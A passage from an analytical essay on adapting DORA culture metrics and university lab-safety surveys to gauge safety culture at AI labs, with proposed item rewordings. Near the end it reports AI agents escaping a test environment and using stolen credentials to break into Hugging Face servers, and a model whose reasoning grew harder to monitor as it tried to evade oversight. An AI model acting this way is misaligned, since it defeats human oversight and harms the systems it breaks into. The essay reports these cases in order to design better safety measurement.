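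In the guide's version, five of the six statements include "on my team" but the messenger statement does not, so some people will presumably answer that one about the whole company and the other five about their team. DORA's 2023 findings are based on answers to the organisation wording, so a lab that copies the guide's team wording cannot assume that those findings apply to its scores.

### What DORA counts as good delivery

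DORA compares culture mainly with how well people deliver software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) divides its measures of deployment (putting a new version of software into use) into throughput, which is how quickly people deploy changes, and instability, which is how often deployments go wrong.

| Group | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lead time for changes | Time from adding a change to the shared code to running it for users |
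| Throughput | Deployment frequency | How often the team deploys |
| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair |
| Instability | Rework rate | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that respond to a problem in live software |

DORA had four measures until 2025, according to *DORA 2025*, a review of the year by Harvey, the programme's lead. Its annual survey relies on people's own estimates instead of system logs. For lead time, respondents choose a band such as "between one week and one month". In 2025, about 24% chose a band under one day and 15% chose one over a month.

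These measures suit a team that runs a shopping website, but they fit model releases badly. A release gate lengthens lead time by design, so a lab that added one would score worse on throughput. The change fail rate counts changes that degrade the service, for example by causing an outage. If a new model helped users break into other people's computers but never slowed down or crashed, its release could count as a success.

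DORA measures service reliability separately, using nine statements in its Core Model. Eight of them cover matters such as whether the team has clear targets, revises them, rehearses for outages and has procedures for incidents. Only one is directly about whether services consistently meet their reliability targets, so a team with good habits and an unreliable service could score well on the set as a whole.

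The questions have also changed over time. The 2023 survey included questions about some of these practices and about how often the service was unavailable, slow or wrong. In DORA's *Survey Questions* for the 2025 report, service reliability is only one item in a list of product qualities that respondents rate. Findings about "reliability" from different years may therefore rest on answers to quite different questions.

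### What a higher culture score goes with

DORA's central claim is that a generative culture predicts both software delivery performance and organizational performance. In 2019, DORA made a similar claim for psychological safety and added productivity to the outcomes. DORA uses "predicts" in the statistical sense, meaning that people who rate their culture highly also tend to report better outcomes, usually in the same survey.

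The best-known number comes from DORA's 2023 report, which reports 30% higher organizational performance for teams with generative cultures. Respondents that year rated how well their organization had met its goals for profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and several other things. Organizational performance is therefore an employee's opinion of the company's results, measured against goals that differ from company to company, and a 30% increase in it does not mean 30% more profit.

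The percentage difference between two average ratings depends on how the scale is numbered. Suppose one group averages 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 and another averages 5.2, which is 30% higher. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the averages would be 3.0 and 4.2, a difference of 40%. A difference expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, would be the same under either numbering.

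The claim about delivery is vague because delivery performance combines speed with stability, and the guide does not separate them. An AI lab would want to know about each, because an open culture has little value as evidence of safety if it helps teams release faster but does nothing to prevent failures. The guide also does not claim that culture predicts service reliability, although it recommends making reliability everyone's job.

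Speed and stability did not always occur together in DORA's 2025 data. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups based on how similar their answers about performance and well-being were. Two groups, each with 20% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. Another group, with 15%, had stable software but released it slowly, and one with 7% had unstable software and low throughput even though its products did well.

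DORA takes the fast and stable groups as evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". These groups show that some teams manage both, but not that a particular team could speed up without breaking more things. In the same report, DORA finds that teams using more AI have higher throughput and more instability, which looks like a trade-off.

A further 17% of respondents had stable systems but high friction (obstacles and needless manual work) and burnout. An unhappy workplace can evidently still produce stable software, so an AI lab should not use delivery figures instead of asking staff about culture.

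### How DORA turns answers into effects

DORA explained its statistical method in detail in 2025. It was trying to estimate the effects of AI adoption, but the same reasoning applies to culture.

The researchers first draw a diagram of what they think causes what. For instance, experienced developers may use AI more and also be more effective for other reasons. Experience is then a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and a fair comparison has to account for it.

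DORA next uses factor analysis, as Jung did for university laboratories, to check whether the items in each scale belong together. Ideally, each item has a loading above 0.50 on its factor. DORA also looks for scores above 0.90 on two common measures of fit, then tests whether the diagram as a whole is consistent with the pattern of answers.

Finally, the researchers estimate how much the outcome differs between people with higher and lower AI adoption when the confounders are equal. They start by assuming that any effect is probably small, so only a fairly large fluke in the data would change their conclusion, a reasonable precaution when one survey tests many outcomes. They report a best estimate with an 89% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 89% probability if the model is right.

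In DORA's worked example, a rise of one standard deviation in AI adoption goes with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in individual effectiveness, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.26. A rise of that size would take someone from the middle of a normal distribution to about the 58th percentile. This is a modest change, but it could be worth having across a large company.

The example uses data from 500 simulated respondents. Other researchers can copy the method but cannot rerun DORA's results, because DORA does not publish the raw survey answers. With those answers, an outsider could try a different diagram or check whether the culture findings hold in AI companies. DORA warns that small changes to the diagram can have large effects on the analysis.

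The method can also adjust only for confounders that the survey measures. A company with excellent managers may have both an open culture and fast delivery. If the survey doesn't measure management well, the analysis will attribute some of the managers' effect to culture. DORA is fairly candid about this and describes its estimates as "principled comparisons", limited because it observes companies instead of running experiments on them.

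### How far to trust the survey

The most serious objection is that the same person reports both the culture and the outcome, so a good mood can raise both ratings. Hong and colleagues' study of university laboratories has the same problem.

If general mood accounted for 20% of the variation in both culture scores and ratings of company performance, and the two had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at 0.2. The axis on DORA's 2025 chart of the effects of AI adoption runs from −0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, so a bias of this size could create an effect as large as many that DORA reports.

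Mood should distort general judgments more than factual answers. Most developers roughly know how often they deploy, but they tend to rate how well their organization met its goals from an overall impression. The link between culture and delivery is therefore more trustworthy than the 30% figure for organizational performance, though the latter is quoted more often.

Each survey is also cross-sectional, meaning it collects all its answers at about the same time, so it cannot show whether culture improved before delivery did. Success may well produce good culture, because it is easy to treat failures as opportunities when there are few of them and the company is making money. Following the same teams for several years would help show which came first, as would changing how some teams work and comparing them with others.

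The respondents are also partly self-selected. DORA recruits many of them through blog posts, email, social media and requests to pass the survey on, and uses paid panels to reach people and industries these routes miss. Readers of DORA's posts have often heard that good teams hold blameless reviews of failures, so they may know which answers a healthy team is supposed to give. The same problem would arise at an AI lab once staff had read about the six statements.

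DORA also recruits individuals, most of whom are probably the only respondents from their teams, so it cannot check whether teammates agree about their culture. Its results therefore describe people who perceive a generative culture. An AI lab could check for agreement by surveying whole teams.

In *DevOps Metrics*, Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, and Mik Kersten, who ran a software tools company, argue that companies should use both surveys and system data because each covers gaps in the other. Logs can record every deployment but not whether an engineer is afraid to report a failed one.

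This is a good argument for using a survey to measure culture, but a weaker one for using it to measure delivery, which is already logged. It would be better to compare surveyed culture with logged deployments and incidents, so that a respondent's mood couldn't affect both measures. AI labs are in a good position to do this because they keep detailed records of training runs, test results and releases.

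Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Companies whose products extract metrics from system logs benefit if customers distrust surveys. DORA has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, and Google sells cloud platforms and AI coding tools. The 2025 report also has commercial sponsors, and it recommends that companies "prioritize and fund" work on internal software platforms. These interests are a good reason to want the raw data, though they don't make the findings false.

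### The 2025 survey and the missing culture items

DORA's latest annual survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and drew 4,867 respondents from more than 100 countries. The researchers also interviewed 78 people, nearly all in the United States. To keep the questionnaire short, DORA randomly assigned each respondent one of four overlapping versions.

DORA's 2025 report focused on AI. In 2024, DORA found that more AI use was associated with lower throughput and more instability. By 2025, the association with throughput had turned positive, but AI use was still associated with more instability. DORA interprets this to mean that teams have learned to work faster with AI, while the systems that should catch their mistakes have not kept pace. It also describes AI as an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

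That interpretation is plausible and directly relevant to AI labs, where models write much of the code. But the change between the two years could have other causes, such as better AI tools or a different mix of respondents. The survey also measured adoption partly by how much people trust AI's output. People who trust it more may check it less, which would explain the instability more specifically than weak systems in general.

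RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, welcomes the 2025 report's broader view of team performance but calls it "squishy". Companies will find the new measures harder to apply and track over time, especially as the groups of teams change from year to year. An AI lab would need a more stable set of questions to tell whether its culture was improving.

DORA's list of questions for its 2025 analysis has a block called "Learning culture" in place of the six culture statements. In it, DORA asks how clear the team's goals are, how regularly the team analyses its performance, whether poor results change its plans and whether its measurements reflect how it is doing. The last question, on whether the team encourages or discourages curiosity, is the closest to Westrum, but none covers whether people are punished for delivering bad news.

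The statements are also missing from DORA's *Survey Questions* for its December 2025 report on AI capabilities. They may still have been in the questionnaire, because these lists cover only the answers that DORA analysed, and a DORA discussion guide describes the 2025 survey as asking about "team culture". Even if they were, DORA's 2025 findings are not evidence about the six statements. DORA still includes them in its Core Model, but a lab that wants an outside comparison will have to use results from around 2023, before AI changed how most developers work.

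More recent data may be slow to arrive. DORA (2025) told readers to expect another survey in 2026, but no annual report based on one seems to have appeared by early December. DORA did publish a report in 2026 on the return on investment from AI-assisted development. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes it as a follow-up to the 2025 report, with a method for calculating financial returns.

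The programme's ownership may be changing too. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, reported in a November headline that Google is leaving DORA. If so, future surveys will need new funding and staff. They might also become more independent, which would address one of the complaints about the research.

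## Which laboratory survey items to keep, reword or drop

If an AI lab copied a university questionnaire and changed only the word "laboratory", some items, such as those about safety goggles, would obviously not apply to programmers. Others would still make sense but measure something different, so each item needs checking.

### Four questions for a borrowed item

The test below is new here and nobody has validated it, so it can only pick out items worth trying.

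1. Does the hazard behind the item exist at an AI lab?
2. Can the respondent observe what the item asks about?
3. Is the referent the person who holds the power there?
4. Does a high score still mean more safety?

An item should be dropped if it asks about a hazard that AI labs don't have. An item with any other fault should be reworded if that would fix it. Changing only names and job titles counts as keeping the item. Keiser and Payne (2017) made that kind of change in *Safety Climate Measurement* when they adapted a general questionnaire for university laboratories. They replaced "supervisor" with the local titles and considered the change routine.

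People often guess about things they can't observe if a survey requires an answer. SOURCE, a questionnaire on research integrity, therefore includes the option "No basis for judging", according to *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities*. An AI lab could add this option to every item. The lab would also learn something useful if half a team chose it for an item about safety reviews.

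| Items about | Hazard exists? | Observable? | Right person? | High score still good? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group head's commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Training before new work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Reword |
| Written procedures | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always | Reword |
| Audits | Yes | Partly | Not always | No | Reword |
| Near-miss documentation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Reword |
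| Freedom to stop work | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Reword |
| Production pressure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Reword |
| Protective equipment | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No | Drop |
| Working alone | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Drop the frequency item, reword the rule |
| Whether the laboratory is safe | Unclear | No | No | No | Drop or split |

### The reasons for each verdict

Items on the group head's commitment to safety can be kept with only the job title changed. They suit AI labs because staff there regularly see their research lead choose between a safety check and a faster result, and the lead usually has the authority to make that choice. Comparing the answers of heads and staff also shows where they disagree. In the University of Maryland's *Research Safety Survey* (2021), 91% of principal investigators said they enforced their laboratory's safety rules, but only 69% of researchers agreed.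 Similarly, 75% of investigators said they gave feedback on safety performance, but only 45% of researchers agreed. These gaps are rough because only an estimated 4–7% of the university's laboratory researchers answered.

Training items are trickier, because respondents can strongly agree that training "is provided" even if the course teaches nothing useful. Scientific American reports that in the survey of 2,400 scientists, two-fifths felt their safety training focused on complying with regulations rather than on making the laboratory safer. A better item would ask whether anyone explained the dangers of a particular kind of work before the respondent started it.

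Similarly, a written procedure can be available without anyone following it, and procedures for open-ended research go out of date quickly. Maryland's item on prior approval for new materials and experiments is more useful. About 92% of principal investigators said their laboratory required such approval, compared with 68% of researchers. The rule is unlikely to restrain the third of researchers who don't recognise it. At an AI lab, the item should specify approval from someone outside the project, since a research lead who approves their own experiment adds no check.

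Asking whether audits are helpful mostly measures how popular they are. *From Survey to Action* reports that 89% of respondents in Cincinnati who knew about audits considered them helpful, and that some critics objected to an adversarial tone. That complaint may be fair, but respondents would also like an auditor who never finds problems. It's better to ask what happens after a review finds a problem.

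Near-miss items need to define "near miss" in a way that fits the work. The US workplace safety regulator's definition includes cases where someone gets around a safety barrier, such as a machine guard, without causing harm. This carries over well to AI labs, where it would include a model that acted outside its test environment but did no damage. The item should ask what the team does, since attitudes can be much better than practice. At Maryland, 82% of respondents saw safety mistakes as a chance to learn, but only 64% said that their laboratory discussed lessons from accidents and near misses. The item should not ask how many near misses people recorded, because a high number could mean either good reporting or bad safeguards.

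Maryland's closest item on stopping work is about feeling comfortable approaching a colleague who is working unsafely. In a university laboratory, speaking to the colleague may be enough. But a large training run involves many people and expensive computing time, so a junior engineer who feels comfortable speaking up may still have no power to pause it. The adapted item should ask whether respondents have that power. A follow-up could ask whether they know of anyone who has used it, because staff may doubt a power that nobody has used.

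Production pressure clearly exists at AI labs, but it may come from above the research lead. A principal investigator can often decide to submit a paper later, whereas executives may set the date of a model release. The lab should therefore ask about senior leaders as well as the lead. Maryland's item also combines money and delay. Someone might report a problem that costs money but keep quiet about one that would delay a launch, so the adapted version should mention only delay.

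AI labs can drop the items on protective equipment, since most of their staff never face the hazards that goggles and gloves protect against. These items also weren't very informative at Maryland, where 92% of principal investigators and 89% of researchers said they wore the required equipment. An AI lab could give the university items unchanged to staff who handle servers, robots or biological samples.

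Working alone in a chemistry laboratory is dangerous partly because nobody is there to help after an accident or notice a mistake. Only the danger of an unnoticed mistake applies to most work at an AI lab. An item on how often people work alone would produce misleading scores there, because a programmer who works from home every day is in no special danger. But an AI lab would still want a rule against one person making a risky change unchecked. Maryland's item on rules for working alone has the largest gap in its published results, with 81% of principal investigators but only 50% of researchers saying that they had clear rules.

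Jung's model includes the respondent's occupation and experience in its score. These are worth recording so that the lab can compare groups, but they should not count towards the lab's own score.

The next table gives possible rewordings of eight items from the University of Maryland's survey report and its item list, *Research Safety Results by Expectation* (2021).

| Original wording | Wording for an AI lab |
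|---|---|
| "PI prioritizes safety over research results." | My research lead prioritizes safety over research results. |
| "Training on handling specific hazardous materials is provided in my lab." | Before I started my current work, someone explained how it could harm people outside the company. |
| "Prior approval is required for new hazardous materials or experimental procedures in my lab." | My team gets approval from outside the project before it tries a new kind of risky experiment. |
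| "Lessons learned from lab accidents and/or near misses are discussed in my lab." | When a safeguard fails, my team records and discusses the failure even if nobody was harmed. |
| "I am comfortable approaching a colleague working unsafely." | I can pause my team's work over a safety concern without getting permission first. |
| "I feel comfortable reporting safety issues even if it costs money or delays research." | I feel comfortable reporting a safety problem even if my report delays a release. |
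| "PI enforces safety rules established for the lab." | My research lead enforces the safety rules that apply to our models. |
| "PI has established clear rules/restrictions for working alone in the lab." | Nobody on my team can weaken a model's safeguards without a second person's approval. |

A suitable item on audits would be "When a safety review finds a problem in my team's work, we fix it before the work continues." The lab could add an item on production pressure from above, such as "Senior leaders delay a release when safety tests are unfinished."

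### Research leads and principal investigators

The strongest reason to borrow from universities is that a principal investigator resembles a research lead at an AI lab. Both run a group that is partly independent of the organisation around it. *Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring* lists the tasks of managing academic research, including allocating resources, setting timelines, making sure people follow the rules, overseeing records and sharing credit fairly. Someone in charge of a training run would do much the same. When a test gives an odd result, the lead can decide whether someone spends a week investigating it or the run continues.

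These decisions happen inside each group, so a company average can hide a group that scores badly. Suppose ten groups of equal size answer an item about their research lead's commitment. If nine groups average 4.2 out of 5 and the tenth averages 2.0, the company average is still about 4.0. That looks fine, but the tenth group may be training the most capable model.

Some evidence suggests that the head of a lab matters. *Leadership, management, and team practices in research labs* (2025) surveyed 570 postdoctoral researchers. Those who rated their principal investigator's leadership and management more highly also reported a better climate for research ethics in their group. But the same people gave both ratings, which may exaggerate the link.

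Evidence that groups differ much from one another is weaker. *Climate of Accountability, Respect, and Ethics Survey (CARES)* presents a questionnaire about how people in research groups treat each other. Among 868 people at a large US university, only about 6% of the variation in overall scores was between units rather than between people in the same unit. Only about 43% of the variation among unit averages reflected real differences. Each unit contained several research groups, however, so differences between those groups would have counted as variation within the unit. The study also measured civility and harassment, and safety may vary more between groups. For now, an AI lab should look for teams with very low scores and pay little attention to small differences in rank.

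Scores from different teams also may not be comparable. Keiser and Payne gave the same nine general items to people in five types of university laboratory and found signs that the items worked differently across the types. Two people with the same view of safety might therefore give different answers because one works with chemicals and the other with computers. An AI lab could have the same problem with a team that tests models for dangerous abilities and a team that builds the billing page, so comparing each team with its own earlier scores would be more reliable.

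Graduate students may depend on one professor for their degree and references, which gives the professor more power than most managers have. By contrast, a research lead at an AI lab answers to executives and may share a training run with separate data, infrastructure and testing teams. An engineer's line manager might have no say in whether the run continues, so the questionnaire should define "my research lead" as the person who decides whether the respondent's main project goes ahead.

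Supervisors' presence in the laboratory also matters. Half of Maryland's principal investigators spent less than two hours a day there, while 58% of researchers spent at least six. About 65% of the principal investigators delegated at least some safety duties. Lab News reports that 40% of supervised scientists in the larger survey said their supervisor didn't regularly check that they were working safely. A lead at an AI lab could likewise care about safety but rarely look at the work, so the lab should ask about commitment and checking separately.

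### Who gets hurt

University items mostly concern injury to the person answering, whereas the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on people outside the company. A chemist who smells solvent or burns a hand knows that something is wrong and has a reason to want it fixed. An engineer who skips a test for dangerous abilities may never meet the person harmed as a result, and may benefit if the model comes out sooner.

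A chemist who agrees that they can report unsafe conditions without fear has probably seen a few unsafe conditions. An AI lab employee may agree because they have never noticed anything to report, so the same score may reflect much less experience.

Hong and colleagues draw a similar contrast between university laboratories and information security. A security breach typically leads to a loss of data, money or reputation, whereas a laboratory accident can injure the user or other people. The researchers expected physical danger to make trust in management especially important, perhaps more important than people's confidence in their own skills. The path from management support to compliance was larger through trust (0.332) than through confidence (0.198), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.117 to 0.465, so there may be no difference. The study also had no information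 security group for comparison. It therefore doesn't show that facing danger personally changes how people respond to management, though this is plausible.

Many injuries in university laboratories also go unreported, which suggests that self-interest motivates reporting less than one might expect. One respondent to the 2,400-person survey dismissed a monkey scratch as bound to happen in that line of work. If people don't always report their own injuries, an AI lab can't assume that its staff will report possible harm to strangers.

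Hospitals are a useful model because their staff's mistakes mainly endanger patients. *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate* used a questionnaire with an item on whether colleagues encourage the respondent to report concerns about patient safety. This item would work well for an AI lab if "patient safety" were replaced with "harm to people outside the company." Another item, "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient," prompts a nurse to see the ward as the person at risk would. It would be harder to adapt, because an engineer asked about using the company's model would probably think of wrong answers and bad code, not of a stranger using it to plan an attack.

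Keiser and Payne's main experiment is the reason to name the harm so plainly. They gave 746 people from university laboratories the nine general items and a second version that added examples from the respondent's own type of laboratory. For people in computer laboratories and laboratories that study human subjects, the examples in an item about checking equipment for faults included wiring and extension cords.

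The examples made little difference in chemical or biological laboratories, where people presumably already knew what "safety" referred to. They seemed to help much more in computer laboratories, where safety climate's correlation with reported injuries strengthened from −0.30 to −0.53 and its correlation with safety knowledge rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Keiser and Payne suggest that people whose work doesn't seem dangerous may be unsure what a general safety item means.

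Only 61 people worked in the computer laboratories, so these figures are uncertain. The study also reports 42 comparisons of this kind, of which about two would look significant by chance. The hazards, such as trips and electric shocks, were also very different from those of a powerful model. But the explanation fits AI labs, where staff may take "safety" to mean anything from building security to a chatbot's politeness. Adding a few words to say which harm is meant takes little effort.

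Faulconer and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to find laboratory supervisors at their university. Some of the staff they contacted weren't sure whether their spaces counted as laboratories, and some at first declined to pass on the survey because they thought their division had no laboratories. An AI lab could lose responses the same way if engineers who prepare data or build internal tools thought a "model safety" survey didn't apply to them. The invitation should explain why their work matters to safety.

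### Splitting "my laboratory is safe"

The broadest item in the university surveys is whether the laboratory is safe, and it does badly on the four-question test. It doesn't name a hazard, so respondents choose their own. Most can see whether an accident has happened recently, but not how likely the next one is. The item also isn't about anyone in particular, so managers couldn't tell from a bad score whose behaviour to change. The worst problem is that a high score may come from good safeguards, harmless work or complacency. In Cincinnati, 96% called their laboratory safe, with little difference between low-risk and high-risk work.

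An AI lab needs to find staff whose practices are unsafe, but asking whether they agree that their team's work is safe may not distinguish them from their colleagues. Someone who maintains the billing page could agree, and so could someone who tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and keeps the results under strict access controls. A third person who runs the same tests but stores the results where hundreds of colleagues can open them could also agree, because nothing has gone wrong so far.

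Two separate questions would do better:

- **Hazard:** If every safeguard on my current work failed, how badly could people outside the company be hurt?
- **Control:** I have seen evidence that the safeguards on my current work are effective.

The billing engineer would report a low hazard, so a weak answer on controls would hardly matter. The other two would report a high hazard, but only the second should be able to point to evidence about controls. Asking what people have seen is also fairer than asking whether the safeguards would succeed, because many staff can't know that.

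The two answers should never be averaged together, since a high hazard rating would then cancel out a weak control rating. The hazard question shouldn't count towards the climate score, for the same reason that Beus and colleagues cut "My job is hazardous" from their measure. An AI lab can use the hazard rating to decide which teams' control answers to read first.

Staff may also underestimate a hazard they see every day. If the safety team has already rated each project's hazards, the lab could use those ratings and ask staff only about controls. If it also asks staff for ratings, it would be worth talking to any team that rates its own work much less hazardous than the safety team did.

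### Items on conduct

Much of what could go wrong at an AI lab involves research conduct more than injury. A researcher might repeat a safety test until the model passes and then report only the last result, or a team lead might leave an awkward finding out of the summary that executives read before a launch. Surveys of research ethics cover this kind of behaviour better than surveys of burns and spills.

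The most promising survey is the Lab Climate for Research Ethics measure, which *Assessing the climate for research ethics in labs* (2022) introduced. It is a brief questionnaire on whether members of a research group think the group values research ethics and is committed to its principles. Because the items are about the group, respondents can describe a problem without confessing to anything themselves.

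The developers tested it on 570 postdoctoral researchers. Its internal consistency was adequate, and its scores correlated with those from an existing measure of climate for research ethics. They did not correlate with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. This is especially encouraging because people have an incentive to flatter themselves or their group when asked about ethics. The evidence is early, and it does not show that groups with low scores go on to commit more misconduct.

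Postdoctoral researchers are also a better match for AI lab staff than the undergraduates in some university safety surveys, because they are trained specialists who do much of the daily research under a powerful group head. An AI lab would still need to test the measure on its software engineers, who may not think of their work as research.

The measure does well on the four-question test. Distorted results are a hazard at an AI lab, and team members can often see how colleagues handle them. Asking about the group makes sense, though the lab should add items about the research lead. A high score would usually be a good sign, but a team could run a reckless experiment and report it honestly. The lab should therefore use the measure alongside the adapted safety items and score it separately. I would change only "lab" to "team", since heavier editing would weaken the link to the existing evidence.

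Conduct items could also come from SOURCE. *Perceptions of research integrity climate differ between academic ranks and disciplinary fields* describes its 28 items, which are rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely") and separate the department from the wider institution. That separation would suit a company where staff trust their team but not the company's executives. The questionnaire is licensed, so an AI lab may need permission to use it.

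One SOURCE item asks how far "pressure to publish has a negative effect on the integrity of research" in the respondent's department. An AI lab could ask how far pressure to release models has a negative effect on the honesty of safety testing in the respondent's team. The lab would have to reverse the scores for this item before averaging.

SOURCE also covers how fairly ethics committees and similar bodies treat researchers, and how well those bodies know the research they review. Fairness is a doubtful measure of safety, because researchers may feel fairly treated by a committee that approves everything. Reviewers' knowledge is a more useful measure, and an AI lab could use the item "The people who approve my team's releases understand the models they review." Staff can judge this from the questions reviewers ask, and a low score would suggest that a release gate is weaker than the written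 procedure implies.

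## Which DORA items to keep, reword or drop

AI lab staff could answer almost every DORA item as written, but the answers can still mislead. Most of the faults below concern whether a high score still means more safety, which was the last question in the test applied to the university items.

### Information and responsibility

"Information is actively sought" doesn't specify which information. A team that studies benchmark results and customer feedback every day could truthfully answer 7, even if nobody looks for signs that the model is dangerous. A better version is "My team actively looks for evidence that would delay a release." Staff have little reason to look for such evidence unless someone expects them to, because finding it delays their own work.

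DORA's guide to culture lists Westrum's three marks of good information: it answers a question the receiver needs answered, it is timely, and the receiver can use it. Even a clear and accurate test report doesn't help with a launch decision if executives get it after the launch. A second item could therefore be "The people who approve a release see the safety test results in time to act on them."

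The item "Responsibilities are shared", which Westrum contrasts with shirking them, could also describe a lab where everyone feels partly responsible for a model's safety but nobody has the job of checking the whole system. People in a group do less about a problem than they would alone because each expects someone else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), not human staff. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

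The program couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for the two least capable ones.

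Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program or notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two groups. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours was given information about how well each program had performed, though it had to quote evidence for every label.

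Telling all the programmers that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap. Making one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, and it worked best when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. The same combination was the most reliable in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. In that task, though, the behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one of the five models.

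AI agents differ from employees in ways that matter here. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, so an agent may stick to its assigned part of a project when a person would ask a colleague about the rest. But the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people, so the study still gives AI labs a reason to be wary of DORA's advice that security and reliability are "everyone's job".

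A safer item is "I can name the person responsible for the safety of the model I work on." The lab could also ask respondents to write the name. If ten engineers on the same project name six different people, the project doesn't have a clear safety owner, even if they all rate the item highly.

### Collaboration with people who want to launch

The item "Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded" describes a practice with both a benefit and a risk for safety. Safety staff who work closely with product staff hear about plans early, when changes are easier to make. But they may also adopt the product team's deadlines and hopes for the model. If a safety reviewer's bonus depends partly on how cooperative product colleagues find them, the reviewer could lose money for rightly blocking a launch.

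Outside review is one way to reduce this risk. OpenAI says in a post on external testing that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies, argues for using both internal and outside reviewers because internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders can offer independent methods and fresh perspectives. Both organisations give reasons to value independence, but neither shows that close collaboration makes internal reviewers more lenient.

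Collaboration seems most useful for finding and fixing problems, and most dangerous in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The lab should therefore use a separate item for each, and a good lab would score highly on both. One item could be "Safety staff join my project early enough to change its plans", and the other could be "The people who judge whether a model is safe do not report to the people launching it."

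### Failures and new ideas

The item "Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system" makes sense if the organisation will survive the failure and can put it right. If a website goes down for ten minutes, the team can restore it and learn from the mistake. But a lab can't take back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone run the model. If the lab then discovers that the model helps people plan attacks, the lesson may improve the next model, but the published one will still be available.

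Dropping the item about failures would be a mistake, because people hide failures when they expect blame. DORA recommends blameless reviews for this reason. It would be better to reword the item to cover failures before a release, for example as "After a failed safety test, my team looks for the cause before it runs the test again." A team that repeats the test until the model passes would score badly.

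"New ideas are welcomed" is the weakest of the six items as a measure of safety, because labs that score high on it may also face greater hazards. A new training method can make a model more capable but harder to control. Labs need to check for such changes, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. According to TNW (2026), its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it tried to evade oversight.

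In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether technical changes to Astra would affect oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting", so it is too early to blame a particular new idea for the change. But a team that eagerly adopted a method that affected oversight in this way could still answer 7 on the item about welcoming new ideas.

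The lab could ask about new safety ideas with the item "My team welcomes ideas for making models safer, even when those ideas slow our work." It could also add "Before we adopt a new training method, someone checks whether it makes the model harder to monitor."

### Who hears the bad news

The messenger statement is the most important of the six for safety, but a recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to answer. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press story on ABC News, 2026). It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

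*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by the three team members but did not disclose specific reasons for firing them.

The researchers give a different account. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI explained verbally that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job."

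*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, also defends Balesni's and Wang's conduct. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning monitorable and, according to the letter, discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. The letter says that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, that Wang asked IT to remove it, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes.

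Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. The researchers and OpenAI each have an interest in defending what they did, and OpenAI has given few details.

An OpenAI employee who accepts the company's account, that the three researchers lost their jobs over information handling, could strongly agree that messengers are not punished, while a colleague who accepts the researchers' account could strongly disagree. Their scores would reflect which account they trust as much as anything they had seen themselves.

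The DORA statement also leaves out who receives the news, although the recipient makes a big difference:

- **A manager** may have to meet the launch date that the news would delay.
- **The board** may have different duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring commitments, notes that the company's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety decisions, and not stockholders' financial interests.
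- **An outside evaluator** is independent of the company, but telling one too much could breach confidentiality.

The lab should therefore ask the question three times: "I could tell [my manager / the board / an outside evaluator we work with] about a serious safety problem without harming my career." The lab could add regulators as a fourth recipient, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require whistleblower protections at AI companies, according to The Information.

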